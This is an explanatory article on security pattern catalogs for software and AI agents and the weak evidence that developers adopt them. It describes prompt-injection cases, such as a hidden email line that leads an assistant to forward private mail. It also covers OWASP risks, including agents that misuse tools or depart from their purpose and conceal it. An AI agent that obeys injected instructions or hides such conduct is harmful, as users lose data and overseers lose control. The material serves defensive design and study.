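# Do Security Pattern Catalogs Change How Developers Build AI Agents?

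## Security patterns, pattern catalogs and AI agents

A security pattern is a written, reusable solution to a recurring security problem, along with the context in which it applies and the consequences of applying it. A pattern catalog is a published collection of these patterns for developers to consult while they design or write software. Software engineers have written security patterns since the late 1990s, and since 2025 researchers and industry groups have also published them for AI agents. In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or calling services, and the software carries them out. The catalogs are meant to help developers build safer agents, but even a sound pattern may not change the code that developers write.

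### What a pattern entry contains

The idea of patterns comes from building architecture. Hafiz, Adamczyk and Johnson (2011), in *Growing a Pattern Language (for Security)*, trace it to Christopher Alexander, whose book *A Pattern Language* has 253 patterns, ranging from the division of a country into towns to the trim on doors and windows. Gamma and colleagues applied the idea to programming in their 1994 book *Design Patterns*. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on agent security, describes the benefit of patterns as a shared vocabulary for programmers who work independently of one another.

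Templates differ, but most entries share four parts. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) lists them as the problem and its context, the forces a designer must balance, the structure of the solution, and the consequences.

Authenticator, a classic security pattern, illustrates how a pattern combines a context, a problem, a solution and consequences. The context is a system with more than one user, such as an operating system. The problem is that an impostor who passes for a legitimate user can do everything that user may do. The solution is to send every login through one component, which hides the details from the rest of the program. The component checks something the person knows (a password), owns (a smart card) or is (a fingerprint), or relies on a trusted third party to do so. One consequence is that developers can replace passwords with smart cards in one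 place, which is also the only place a reviewer has to examine. The drawbacks are that users have an extra step, a fault in the component affects everybody, and a single route around it undoes the protection. Without the context and consequences, the pattern would amount to advice to check who people are.

*Security Patterns* (Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan, 2018) dates the field to a 1997 paper by Yoder and Barcalow and identifies 403 relevant papers up to the end of 2017. By 2011 there were three books of security patterns, with 46, 23 and 18 patterns, and several smaller catalogs. Hafiz and colleagues counted 174 published patterns and reduced them to 96 by merging overlaps. The Authenticator pattern, for example, had appeared under five names, including Security Provider, Authenticated Session and Direct Authentication. By 2020 the total had reached about 500 patterns, but practitioners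 seldom used the classic catalogs.

Hafiz and colleagues considered even 96 patterns too many for a developer to handle. They tried several ways of sorting them and concluded that a good category narrows the options to a handful but doesn't help a developer choose among them. They turned instead to a pattern language, a collection that also records how patterns relate, such as which is more general and which usually comes next. Most published collections are catalogs that don't record these relationships.

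Other kinds of security guidance resemble patterns. A security tactic is a single design decision that resists, detects or recovers from attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends a number of them to organisations that deploy agents, including sandboxing (running the agent in an enclosed environment), least privilege (granting only the access a task needs) and validating inputs and outputs. Patterns are built from tactics; Authenticator combines a single point of entry with an identity check. A checklist is a set of things to do, without a design that connects them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), for instance, has a checklist of first actions for heads of information security. And a list of risks is organised by what can go wrong. (One trap in the vocabulary: MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalog of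 attacks on AI systems, uses "tactic" for a goal of the attacker.)

### Agents, prompt injection and MCP

An agent works in a loop. After a user makes a request, the language model outputs an action, such as searching the user's inbox. The surrounding software performs the search and adds the results to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then outputs the next action. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do this inside a software project, where they read files, edit them and run commands. Many projects now contain an instruction file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which is a plain text file that the coding agent reads before it works. Developers use it for build commands, house style and sometimes security rules. The file only adds text to the context, so it can't enforce those rules the way a built-in control can. The software applies a built-in control,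 such as a permission rule, regardless of what the model outputs.

In a prompt injection attack, an agent follows instructions that an attacker has placed in text it reads. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates this with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises a user's mail and sends replies. An attacker sends the user a spam message with a hidden line telling the assistant to collect private messages from the inbox and forward them. When Email-Bot opens the spam to summarise it, the hidden line enters the same context as the user's request, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. If Email-Bot follows the line, it can carry out the theft because it already has access to the inbox and a tool for sending mail.

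The name is an analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which input to a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix SQL injection because databases let them mark input as data, but language models have no dependable equivalent. Filters for suspicious text make attacks harder but can't guarantee that they will fail.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has widened the range of text that reaches an agent. MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers, so developers do not have to write separate connecting code for each vendor. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) argues that MCP's central weakness comes from the same feature that makes it convenient: tool descriptions, document contents and call outputs all enter the model's context in the same natural language as the instructions. A server's developer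 can check credentials and limit permissions with ordinary, testable code, but no code on the server can restore the boundary between data and commands once the content is in the context.

### Six patterns against prompt injection

The best-known collection of agent safety patterns is *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, published in June 2025 by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they rely on the current kind of language model, so they ask which narrower agents can be both useful and resistant to prompt injection. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2025) puts this more starkly, advising readers to assume that anyone who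 can slip text into the context controls everything the model does next.

Six patterns follow from the principle, and each one buys safety with some loss of usefulness.

The action-selector pattern is the strictest. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results. A customer service chatbot, for example, might only be able to retrieve a link to the last order or point to the password settings. An agent built this way cannot summarise an email or a web page, or answer a request that the developer did not foresee.

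Under plan-then-execute, the model can work with tool output, but it must fix its list of actions before any untrusted data arrives. If asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then writing one email to one address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third action, but it can still rewrite the body of the email. The pattern also rules out any task in which the next step depends on the result of the previous one. The fixed list offers less protection when its tools are broad. For example, an agent that has committed only to finding and moving files could still be led to find sensitive ones and move them to a public network drive.

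The LLM map-reduce pattern gives each untrusted document to a separate model instance that has no harmful tools and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A second step combines the answers. If the task is to gather this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, then at worst the system counts a malicious file as an invoice. Restricting the answers also loses nuance. For example, a shopping assistant built this way reduces each review to set categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and discards anything else the reviewer said.

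Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in April 2023, and map-reduce is a special case of it. A privileged model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an email address from a web page, the privileged model receives only a label such as $VAR, and ordinary software substitutes the real address when the email is sent. The privileged model therefore cannot adjust its plan to what the text says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a small loss for an email assistant, which shouldn't take new instructions from strangers' messages anyway, but it is a large loss for a coding agent. In their safest design, the coding agent sees outside code only as a formal description of its functions, without examples or explanations, and with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. Willison wonders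 whether a 30-character function name could still hide a command.

The code-then-execute pattern replaces the plan with a complete program. The model writes the program in advance, and the program then runs on the untrusted data. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, works this way and uses a restricted programming language so that the software can track which values derive from untrusted sources. The agent may not change the program in response to what it finds. In one of the case studies, an assistant answers questions from a database. Because the model is separated from the data, it can no longer look at the results of a query and judge whether they answer the question.

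Context-minimization defends against a different attacker, the user. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to produce a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's message from the context before the model writes a reply from the results. The reply therefore cannot address anything the query left out. A medical chatbot built this way could not respond to any remark by the patient that was missing from the summary of symptoms.

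None of the six patterns removes prompt injection altogether. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses the Dual LLM pattern formally and finds that an injection cannot add tool calls but can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. In one example, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, and the fixed plan sends it. Tagging the notes as private blocks that leak. But if the plan branches on an answer from the quarantined model, an injection can make the choice of branch depend on the notes, so the branch taken reveals a bit of information about them even though no tagged data leaves the system.

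Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise combining patterns, and they apply theirs to ten imagined applications, from a booking assistant to a résumé screener. They put measures such as sandboxing and user confirmation in an appendix of best practices because every agent should have those as far as possible, whereas developers choose among the patterns because each has trade-offs. Researchers have continued to use the Dual LLM idea. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that later architectures that separate untrusted text from privileged action typically use either it or a multi-stage workflow.

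### The Rule of Two and the OWASP lists

In October 2025 Meta published a shorter piece of guidance. Its Agents Rule of Two says that within one session an agent should have at most two of three properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. It needs supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check, or it has to start a new session with an empty context. Email-Bot has all three, and its developers can remove any one of them by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, keeping it away from real private data, or requiring a person to approve drafts to anyone but trusted recipients. The rule builds on a policy for the Chromium browser and on what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: private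 data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other ordinary measures, and warns that a design can satisfy it and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

The Rule of Two is a condition that a design has to meet. The developer decides how to meet it and might well use one of the six patterns.

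Lists of risks start from what can go wrong rather than from solutions. The best known come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose top-ten lists have long been a common reference in web security. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced OWASP's list for agents on 9 December 2025. The explanations below draw on *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders.

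| Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text in an email or document replaces the user's goal with an attacker's |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent turns a legitimate tool to harm, such as deleting valid records as "old" |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials it inherited from a user or another agent |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool or MCP server loaded at run time carries malicious content |
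| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code during an ordinary task |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False content in stored memory steers later sessions |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One false alert leads a chain of agents to shut systems down |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful |
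| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and may conceal it |

OWASP (2025) lists mitigations for each risk and offers companion material, including a practical guide to securing agents and a deliberately vulnerable practice application. But the mitigations are mostly tactics, such as restricting the scope of tools, signing messages between agents, and validating content before it enters memory. The ASI01 entry, for example, explains goal hijacking and lists measures that reduce it, whereas the Dual LLM pattern gives developers a particular arrangement of components and describes what the agent will no longer be able to do. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gave OWASP's work on agents the highest composite score of the frameworks it compared, with the best coverage of the design phase, so risk lists and design patterns may well complement each other.

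OWASP has a separate top ten for MCP. Krakauer and Schaad point out that it lists what is at risk but doesn't identify the layer of a system where a developer can fix it. They sort its entries by whether the fix belongs in the server, in the infrastructure between servers, or only in the protocol itself. Another OWASP list, on the skills that users add to agents, was still an incubator project in April 2026, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026).

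### New catalogs in 2026

Several catalogs for agents have appeared since. In February 2026, Open Security Architecture, a long-standing catalog project, published its first new security pattern in over a decade and soon expanded it into five, according to its *OSA AI Security Suite*. Seven topics, including prompt injection, had each appeared in two or three draft patterns, so the project redrew the boundaries to give each pattern its own question and audience.

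One of the five, by Aurelius and Vitruvius in *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks*, has the classic parts, including a useful section on when not to apply it (for example, when a company's AI only answers prompts and has no tools). It is much broader than Authenticator, covering seven areas and 33 controls, from the isolation of each agent to incident response, and it assigns work to business owners as well as developers. Its OWASP references no longer match the final list. It gives ASI-10 as "Cross-Agent Trust Exploitation", but OWASP's ASI-10 is Rogue Agents, so a developer who follows the reference will find the wrong risk. It also cites an ASI-11, which does not exist.

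*Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* has 46 patterns for agents in general, with security as one concern among many. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) has twelve, eight of which adapt familiar ideas such as rate limiting. Prompt Guard, one of the new patterns, compares input with known forms of injection before each call to the model, and its entry lists false alarms as a usability drawback. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues distinguish this sort of heuristic filter from their own patterns because it guarantees nothing, so the label "pattern" indicates little about how strong a protection is.

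*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that patterns are worth writing down when people keep reinventing them, because a name and a description give them a common reference point that can outlast any single implementation. Between April and July 2026, for example, four independent papers introduced the same safeguard, a scan of tool output before it re-enters the model's context.

### The uptake chain

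Whether a catalog makes agents safer depends on five steps, called the uptake chain: developers must know a pattern, choose it for their project, implement it fully, keep it as the code changes, and have fewer security failures as a result.

A catalog can fail at any of the five points. For example, a team building an email assistant could reasonably use the Dual LLM pattern but may never have heard of it. The team may know the pattern but reject it because the product is supposed to react to what messages say. Or it may build both models but pass the quarantined model's summary to the privileged one as ordinary text, including any injected instructions. This is a partial implementation, meaning that the code contains the pattern but lacks a step or route on which its protection depends. A team that implements the pattern correctly may still undo its protection a few months later by adding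 a feature that gives the privileged model direct access to attachments. Even if the design stays intact, attackers may get in with a stolen password, which the pattern was never meant to stop.

Losses at each step of the chain multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the developers who could use a pattern know it, half of those choose it, half of those implement it fully, and half of those keep it intact. Only one project in sixteen then has the protection, and it may still not prevent real attacks. Each step also needs different evidence. Download counts indicate, at most, how many developers know a pattern. A search of public code for two cooperating models would find partial implementations as well as complete ones. Testing whether the pattern prevents attacks requires a comparison of security failures.

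## Whether a catalog leads developers to choose safer designs

Developers must know a pattern and choose it before it can affect their designs, and few developers of conventional software seem to have done both. *Security Patterns 2.0* (van den Berghe, Yskout and Joosen, 2018) reports that just over 20% of the Chinese practitioners in a 2011 survey by Elahi and colleagues had ever used a security pattern.

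A developer who used a pattern only once in their career, such as Authenticator in a project ten years earlier, counts as a user, so the share who regularly consulted a catalog was presumably smaller. But a question about security patterns can miss developers who build a pattern's solution without knowing its name. As van den Berghe and colleagues point out, most web applications ask for a username and password and then keep the user logged in for a session. Published patterns describe this arrangement, but many of the people who built it may never have read them. Finding a catalog's patterns in code therefore doesn't by itself show that the catalog influenced developers, because patterns record solutions that developers were already using.

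The number of developers who have heard of a catalog is also a poor guide to how many use it. *On the Development of A Black Box Security Test Pattern Catalog* (Smith and Williams, 2011) cites a survey of consultants in information security and software development, in which 81% knew of formal methods for secure development but only 30% had adopted one. Adopting a formal method is a bigger commitment than using a single pattern, so these rates don't apply directly to catalogs. Still, a catalog could easily have fewer than half as many users as people who have heard of it.

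### How researchers have evaluated patterns

Finding out whether a catalog improves the designs of people who consult it requires comparing designers who have patterns with designers who don't, which surveys of use don't do. Researchers have seldom made this comparison. Of the 274 papers that Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan analysed, 52% developed patterns, 35% dealt with ways of using them, and 8% (23 papers) evaluated them. Most of the evaluations favoured patterns, but 71% relied on qualitative methods, often expert opinion, and only 24% on quantitative ones.

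*Systematic Literature Review of Security Pattern Research* (2021) found evaluations in about half of its 240 papers, a much more encouraging figure than the earlier review's. The two reviews are largely consistent, because the later one left out papers that only propose a pattern and counted evaluations of any kind, including those in papers mainly about something else. Case studies appeared in 19.5% of the papers and worked examples in 15%, while another 12.9% didn't specify a method. Only 4.1%, or about ten papers, reported experiments, and the review calls stricter methods such as controlled experiments "almost nonexistent".

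A case study can show that the inventors of a method are able to apply it, but not that other developers would choose it or what they would have built without it. The pattern community's own form of review, called shepherding, doesn't provide this evidence either. In shepherding, an experienced pattern writer advises someone who is writing a new pattern. De Muijnck-Hughes and Duncan (2013), in *Issues Affecting Security Design Pattern Engineering*, object that this process assesses how well the pattern is written up but doesn't examine the solution itself.

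### The banking system experiment

The most direct test is *Do security patterns really help designers?* (Yskout et al., 2015). In this study, 32 teams of master's students on a software architecture course designed a banking system of realistic size, some with security patterns and some without. The researchers chose students because advocates often recommend security patterns for designers without much security expertise. They detected no difference in how secure the designs were or how productive the teams were, although the teams preferred to work with patterns.

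A study of 32 teams can produce a null result even when patterns make a sizable difference. Suppose that sixteen teams used patterns and sixteen did not. The uncertainty in the difference between the two groups' averages (its standard error) is the square root of 1/16 + 1/16, or about 0.35 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread among teams in the same group. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or roughly one standard deviation.

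That would be a very large effect. If teams without patterns scored 60 out of 100 for security on average, with a standard deviation of 10, patterns would have to raise the average to 70. A rise to 65 would still be useful, but an experiment of this size would miss it about 70% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 128 teams.

The result is evidence against the claim that a catalog transforms the work of inexperienced designers, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or moderate harm. Even if the two groups' average scores had been identical, the 95% confidence interval would have ranged from about 0.7 standard deviations in favour of patterns to 0.7 against.

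Developers' feedback can be a misleading way to judge a catalog. The teams preferred having patterns, so the catalog would have looked like a success if the researchers had asked only about that. Perhaps the teams liked having a starting point, or names for the things they were discussing, which are real benefits even if the resulting design is no safer.

The teams in one group of the experiment had patterns to work with from the start. A team in a company first has to hear of a catalog and decide to open it, and the experiment also did not test whether teams would do this.

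### Finding the right pattern

A designer choosing from a catalog can have many entries to compare. *A catalogue associating security patterns and attack steps to design secure applications* mentions catalogs of up to 180 patterns and warns that the growing number makes the choice harder. One common remedy is to annotate each entry to guide the reader towards a suitable pattern.

Yskout and colleagues (2012), in *Does organizing security patterns focus architectural choices?*, tested the annotations on 90 master's students, who used patterns to harden a software architecture in several design tasks. With the annotations, the students had fewer alternatives to consider before choosing a pattern, but they did not finish sooner. One plausible explanation is that most of the time goes into understanding the few serious candidates and how each would affect the design, and a shorter list doesn't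 help much with that. Hafiz and colleagues found the same limit when they sorted their own collection.

Starting from the attack may be more useful. *An Advanced Approach for Choosing Security Patterns and Checking their Implementation* (2020) builds on an evaluation with 24 participants, in which a guided threat-modelling stage helped them choose patterns more easily and test security more effectively. Threat modelling means working out how someone might attack a system before deciding on its defences. Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan see a similar advantage in misuse patterns, which describe an attack step by step and then point to the security patterns that counter it. They argue that developers usually have a problem and need a solution, so a catalog of solutions makes them search in the wrong direction. But misuse patterns accounted for only 8% of the papers that presented new patterns.

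Agent developers face the same split between OWASP's list of risks and the six prompt injection patterns. A direct link between the two would probably help a developer who is worried about goal hijacking.

### Experiments in which patterns helped

Some experiments have had clearly favourable results. *Evaluation of the Pattern-based method for Secure Development (PbSD)* (Abramov et al., 2012) compared two ways of specifying who may read or change which data when designing a database. In a hospital, for instance, a nurse might be allowed to see the rows for patients on her own ward but not the column with their billing details. One group of participants used the pattern-based method, while the other wrote the rules directly in SQL with VPD, an Oracle feature for restricting access to particular data. The group using patterns wrote better specifications for tables, columns and rows, took less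 time, and found their method clearer and easier to use.

This is good evidence for the method, but the method does much more than a catalog. It guides the designer, checks the design against the organisation's security policy, and generates the database schema (the definition of the tables and their structure). A designer with only written patterns would have to do all of that unaided. Abramov and colleagues suggest that patterns in general may have similar benefits, but say this needs further study.

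Smith and Williams wrote patterns for a different job, testing finished software for security holes. Their catalog has six patterns, each a template with blanks. In the input validation pattern, the tester logs in as a registered user, opens the screen for editing a certain kind of record, and types an attack string from a list into one of its fields. The tester repeats this with five attacks in each of five fields. The system passes if it politely rejects the input, keeps its data intact and reveals nothing sensitive in its error messages. The tester uses keywords in the software's requirements to find where the pattern applies. If a requirement says that users can "modify" a patient's demographic information, "modify" signals that there is probably an input field to attack, and the tester copies "demographic information" into the blank.

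Smith and Williams derived 137 tests from 284 written requirements for health record software and ran them on five systems that together held the records of about 59 million patients. Of the 685 test runs, 253 (37%) exposed a vulnerability. Some were design flaws that automated scanners don't typically find. The researchers ran the tests themselves, so these figures show that the security test patterns were good, but not that other people would use them well. Their later experiment, *On the Effective Use of Security Test Patterns* (2012), tested whether others could. According to Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan's summary, novices with the patterns could write tests similar to those of experts.

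The best-replicated evidence concerns security requirements, the statements of what a system must protect. These are easy to overlook because ordinary requirements only imply them. *Identifying the Implied*, by Riaz, King and colleagues, gives the example of a hospital system that must let staff view a patient's discharge instructions. This requirement doesn't mention security, but it implies that the instructions should stay confidential and that the system should record who looked at them. The researchers' tool identifies the security goals each sentence implies and suggests templates for the missing requirements. A person then selects the relevant templates and fills them in.

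The original experiment, with 50 graduate students in North Carolina, compared those who received these suggestions with those who received no templates. The researchers repeated it at the University of Trento, again in North Carolina and at the University of Costa Rica. In two of the three replications, the group with templates covered significantly more of the security requirements and worked more efficiently. On average, that group found 84% more of the requirements on the researchers' reference list. Of the 111 people who had used the templates, 80% were in favour of them. Individual participants could still miss a number of requirements when using the templates.

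Riaz and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say that all experiments but one, by Zhang and Budgen in 2012, have shown that patterns, catalogs or similar sources improve the performance of novices. The banking system experiment, which they cite in the same passage, showed no such improvement.

Templates may have helped where the banking teams' patterns did not because participants in the successful experiments had much less to decide. This explanation is tentative, since the studies also differ in their tasks, measures and sample sizes. The requirements tool selected templates for the sentence each participant was working on, the test patterns came with blanks to fill in, and the database method turned the finished design into a schema. The banking teams had to work out which patterns suited their system and how to fit them into a large design. If this difference explains the results,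 a catalog on its own is the weakest way to deliver a pattern, and people who write catalogs should focus on getting the right entry to developers when they need it.

### Why developers pass patterns over

Researchers disagree about why so few developers use security patterns, and the answer affects what a catalog's authors ought to fix.

A common explanation is poor documentation, which Yskout and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for their null result. Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan report a similar complaint from Bunke, who found that security patterns lack concrete code examples. If poor documentation is the cause, rewriting the catalog entries would fix the problem.

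Other researchers blame the difficulty of finding a pattern. De Muijnck-Hughes and Duncan cite a count of 409 security patterns published between 1997 and 2010, most of them in academic papers that many developers can't access, with no central repository. Authors also use different headings for the same kind of content, which makes it hard to compare two patterns or notice that they are alike. Yskout's doctoral thesis, *Connecting Security Requirements and Software Architecture with Patterns*, concludes that there are already enough patterns for building secure software and that they mainly need organising. Yet organising patterns had mixed results in the experiments. Annotations shortened the list of candidates but saved no time, and the banking teams who had patterns did no better, as far as the researchers could tell, than those who had none.

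Van den Berghe and colleagues think both explanations describe symptoms, and that developers ignore security patterns because the patterns don't address the problems developers face. Most entries explain how to package a security feature so that it is easy to maintain, but designers need to know how to avoid the mistakes that let attackers in. This diagnosis comes partly from Yskout, one of the three, who had already tried organising patterns and testing them.

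Their main example is the Authenticator pattern. Its entry describes checking who someone is and then issuing a proof of identity, with one diagram of how the concepts relate and another that mostly repeats the order of events. The entry is correct, but a designer adding a login page to a web shop still has to decide how to store and check passwords, how to tie the proof of identity to the right customer, and when to check that proof again as the customer moves between pages. A mistake in any of these decisions could let an attacker in. Other patterns, such as Credential and Single Access Point, help with some of them, but the designer has to find those patterns and combine them correctly.

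The Security Session pattern, which covers what happens after login, has similar gaps. It has the designer store the user's access rights in a session object and give each session an identifier. Anyone who steals or guesses the identifier can act as the user. The pattern recommends unique, hard-to-guess identifiers but includes no guidance on how to create them and almost none on keeping them secret. Neither pattern defines the attacker, so designers have to work out for themselves that a login offers little protection against a dishonest employee.

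Van den Berghe and colleagues illustrate the approach they prefer by redrawing login and session as a single design made of security building blocks. The design has two data stores, one for hashed passwords (scrambled so that a thief can't simply read them) and one for sessions. It requires the system to enforce a check when it opens a session and when a later request arrives with a session identifier. It marks where the system creates the identifier, and the designer can attach the requirements "unique" and "hard to guess" there. It also shows an attacker and the routes along which the password and identifier travel, which makes clear what needs protecting in transit. They acknowledge that the example is incomplete because it omits logging out and changing a password.

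The critique of Authenticator is convincing, but it may not explain why developers ignore patterns. The critics base their argument on a close reading of two patterns, though they say that others have similar faults, and they present it as a belief, without a survey or an experiment. The banking result fits their account, but it fits poor documentation just as well, and to someone reading the entry, missing advice about session identifiers is poor documentation. If poor documentation is the problem, better examples and clearer writing would be enough, but if the critics are right, catalog writers have to start again from the flaws they want to prevent. Van den Berghe and his two colleagues took the second approach and published their own catalog, *A Reimagined Catalogue of Software Security Patterns* (2022).

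They also observe that practitioners seem more likely to consult practical guidance such as OWASP's cheat sheets, which are short guides to particular security tasks. In their opinion, these are security patterns under another name. If so, a survey that asks about "security patterns" understates how much developers rely on written, reusable solutions, and developers may prefer a more convenient format to the classic catalogs.

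Some agent safety patterns meet this critique better than Authenticator did. The Dual LLM pattern, for example, makes clear who the attacker is and what may pass between its two models. It leaves designers plenty to work out, but it does address the flaw the design is meant to prevent. The much broader agent pattern from Open Security Architecture leaves readers to figure out more of how the parts fit together.

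### From student exercises to professional code

Most participants in these experiments were students. Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan caution that students may differ from software developers in motivation and expertise. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Experienced developers may already know the solutions in a catalog and so gain less from it, but they may also be better at recognising when a pattern fits and at filling in what it leaves out.

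In *Mitigating Security Threats Using Tactics and Patterns*, Pedraza-García, Noël and colleagues (2016) asked 40 undergraduates to analyse and improve the design of a simple tsunami alert system. On a scale from 1 to 5 for dealing with threats, students who used a method based on patterns scored 3.0 on average, while those who used a method based on tactics scored 1.9. The two methods differed in other respects too, so the patterns may not explain the whole gap. Earlier studies with professionals had suggested that tactics worked better, and Pedraza-García and colleagues suspect that novices benefit more from detailed advice than from high-level concepts. If so, a catalog format that works well for newcomers to agent development could be the wrong one for a senior security engineer.

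The exercises also differ from paid work in ways that probably make patterns look more useful than they would be in practice. The students in the 2012 experiment had explicit instructions to harden an architecture, while a professional team has to weigh security against features, speed and cost. The team usually has existing code as well, and a pattern that looks easy to use in a new design can be hard to fit into a running system. These differences matter for agents because a company that chooses the restrictive action-selector pattern may have to give up the feature its customers are paying for, a loss that students don't face.

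Finally, a design exercise ends before anyone writes the program. Developers can implement the same design in many ways, and Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan note that these choices can greatly affect the finished software. A team that picks the right pattern may still leave out a step the pattern needs to work.

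## How patterns go wrong when they are put into code

After a team chooses a pattern, someone has to turn its prose and diagrams into code, and other people have to maintain that code for years. The protection can fail in at least five ways during this work. The table illustrates them with the Authenticator pattern, which sends every login through a single component.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
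|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The developer misunderstands what the pattern requires | Every page checks passwords for itself, because the developer thinks the pattern just means asking for one |
| Wrong fit | The developer understands the pattern but maps its parts wrongly onto the application | The component runs in the user's browser, where an attacker can strip out the check |
| Coding error | The design is right but the program has a bug | The component treats a failed database lookup as a successful login |
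| Missed route | The protection works, but another path leads around it | The web pages use the component, but the mobile app does not |
| Erosion | A later change breaks a complete implementation | A developer removes the call to the component while fixing something else |

*Automated Reusable Tests for Mitigating Secure Pattern Interpretation Errors* (Cunha and Pombo, 2023) distinguishes between misreading, wrong fit and coding errors. Missed routes and erosion are easier to see in large programs with a long history. The categories overlap, since misreading a pattern can cause a developer to miss a route, but the remedies differ. For example, a clearer catalog entry can prevent misreading, but it won't stop someone from deleting a call later.

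### Correct behaviour, wrong structure

Cunha and Pombo had 70 junior programmers implement three security patterns. All had a bachelor's degree and were familiar with programming patterns, but none had implemented a security pattern before.

One of the three, Secure Factory, puts a single component, the factory, in charge of creating objects, which keeps the rules about who may see what separate from the rest of the program. In the exercise, a client asked the factory for a user's record and presented a token with the client's own profile. The factory had to fill in every field if the record belonged to the client, and only the public fields otherwise. Almost all of the programs returned the right data, but they often lacked the structure the pattern prescribes. Only about two-thirds of the programmers could explain the pattern after implementing it, so a good number must have written code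 that returned the right data without understanding the pattern.

The programmers did better with Secure Chain of Responsibility, which passes a request along a series of handlers until one accepts the user's credentials. For instance, a search for a user ran without logging for full administrators, ran with a log entry for limited administrators, and ended in an error for everyone else. Cunha and Pombo attribute the improvement to practice. The programmers understood Secure Builder Factory least, and it has the most interacting parts. Across the three patterns, the main source of design errors was fitting the pattern to the application.

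If a program returned the right data, a wrong structure may not have mattered during the exercise. The right structure helps later, when someone adds a new kind of user and needs to find all the rules in one place. The study measured how closely programs followed the patterns but did not test whether anyone could break into the programs, so it is evidence of partial implementation but not of vulnerabilities.

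Cunha and Pombo then wrote reusable tests for each pattern. A programmer labels the parts of the program that make up the pattern, such as the factory class, and the test checks that they fit together. For Secure Factory, it checks that the concrete factory inherits from an abstract one, that both contain the method for requesting an object, and that this method takes a credential as input. The same programmers repeated the assignment with these tests, without being told what was wrong with their first attempts, and this time none of the programs had structural errors.

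This result is weaker than it sounds. No control group repeated the task without tests, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. More importantly, the tests checked the same structures that the researchers scored, so anyone who kept working until the tests passed was bound to get a perfect score. The tests also miss errors outside the structure, such as a factory that has every label in the right place but exposes private fields to unauthorized users.

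Even so, shipping tests with a pattern seems like a good idea. The labels show programmers which parts to build, and the tests keep running after those programmers have left. A catalog would also need tests of behaviour, such as one that requests a stranger's record and fails if a private field comes back.

### Slips and misunderstandings

A programming contest shows more clearly which errors lead to break-ins. In *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) analysed 94 projects by teams that wrote a program with security requirements and then attacked one another's work. Depending on the year, the program was a tamper-resistant log, a link between a cash machine and a bank, or a database whose owners decide who may read what. The participants had nearly nine years of development experience on average. Many had just finished a 24-week series of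 courses that covered secure coding and cryptography, according to USENIX's *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests* (2020). Like developers who use a pattern catalog, they had to turn known protections into code, though they weren't working from a catalog.

The projects had 182 distinct vulnerabilities. In half of the projects, the team left out a protection it needed. In 56%, the team tried to add a protection but misunderstood how it works. The team made a simple programming mistake in only 21%.

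One team made a mistake in defending against replay attacks, in which an attacker records a valid message, such as an order to withdraw $100, and sends it again. The usual defence is to put a one-time number, called a nonce, on each message and reject any message whose nonce has appeared before. The team's function rejected old messages and raised an error if a message's nonce was in a list of previous ones, but it never added new nonces to the list. The list stayed empty, so an attacker could replay any message until it was old enough to be rejected.

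Another team's error was harder to spot. The team's encryption needed a different nonce for every message, so it used a counter that started at 1337 and went up by one each time. But the client restarted for each transaction, which reset the counter, so every message to the server used the same nonce. The server's counter also started at 1337, so in the first transaction the messages in both directions shared a nonce too. The team needed to save the counter between transactions and give the client and the server different starting numbers. The code did what the team intended, so rereading it would not have helped unless the reader also thought about how the two programs ran.

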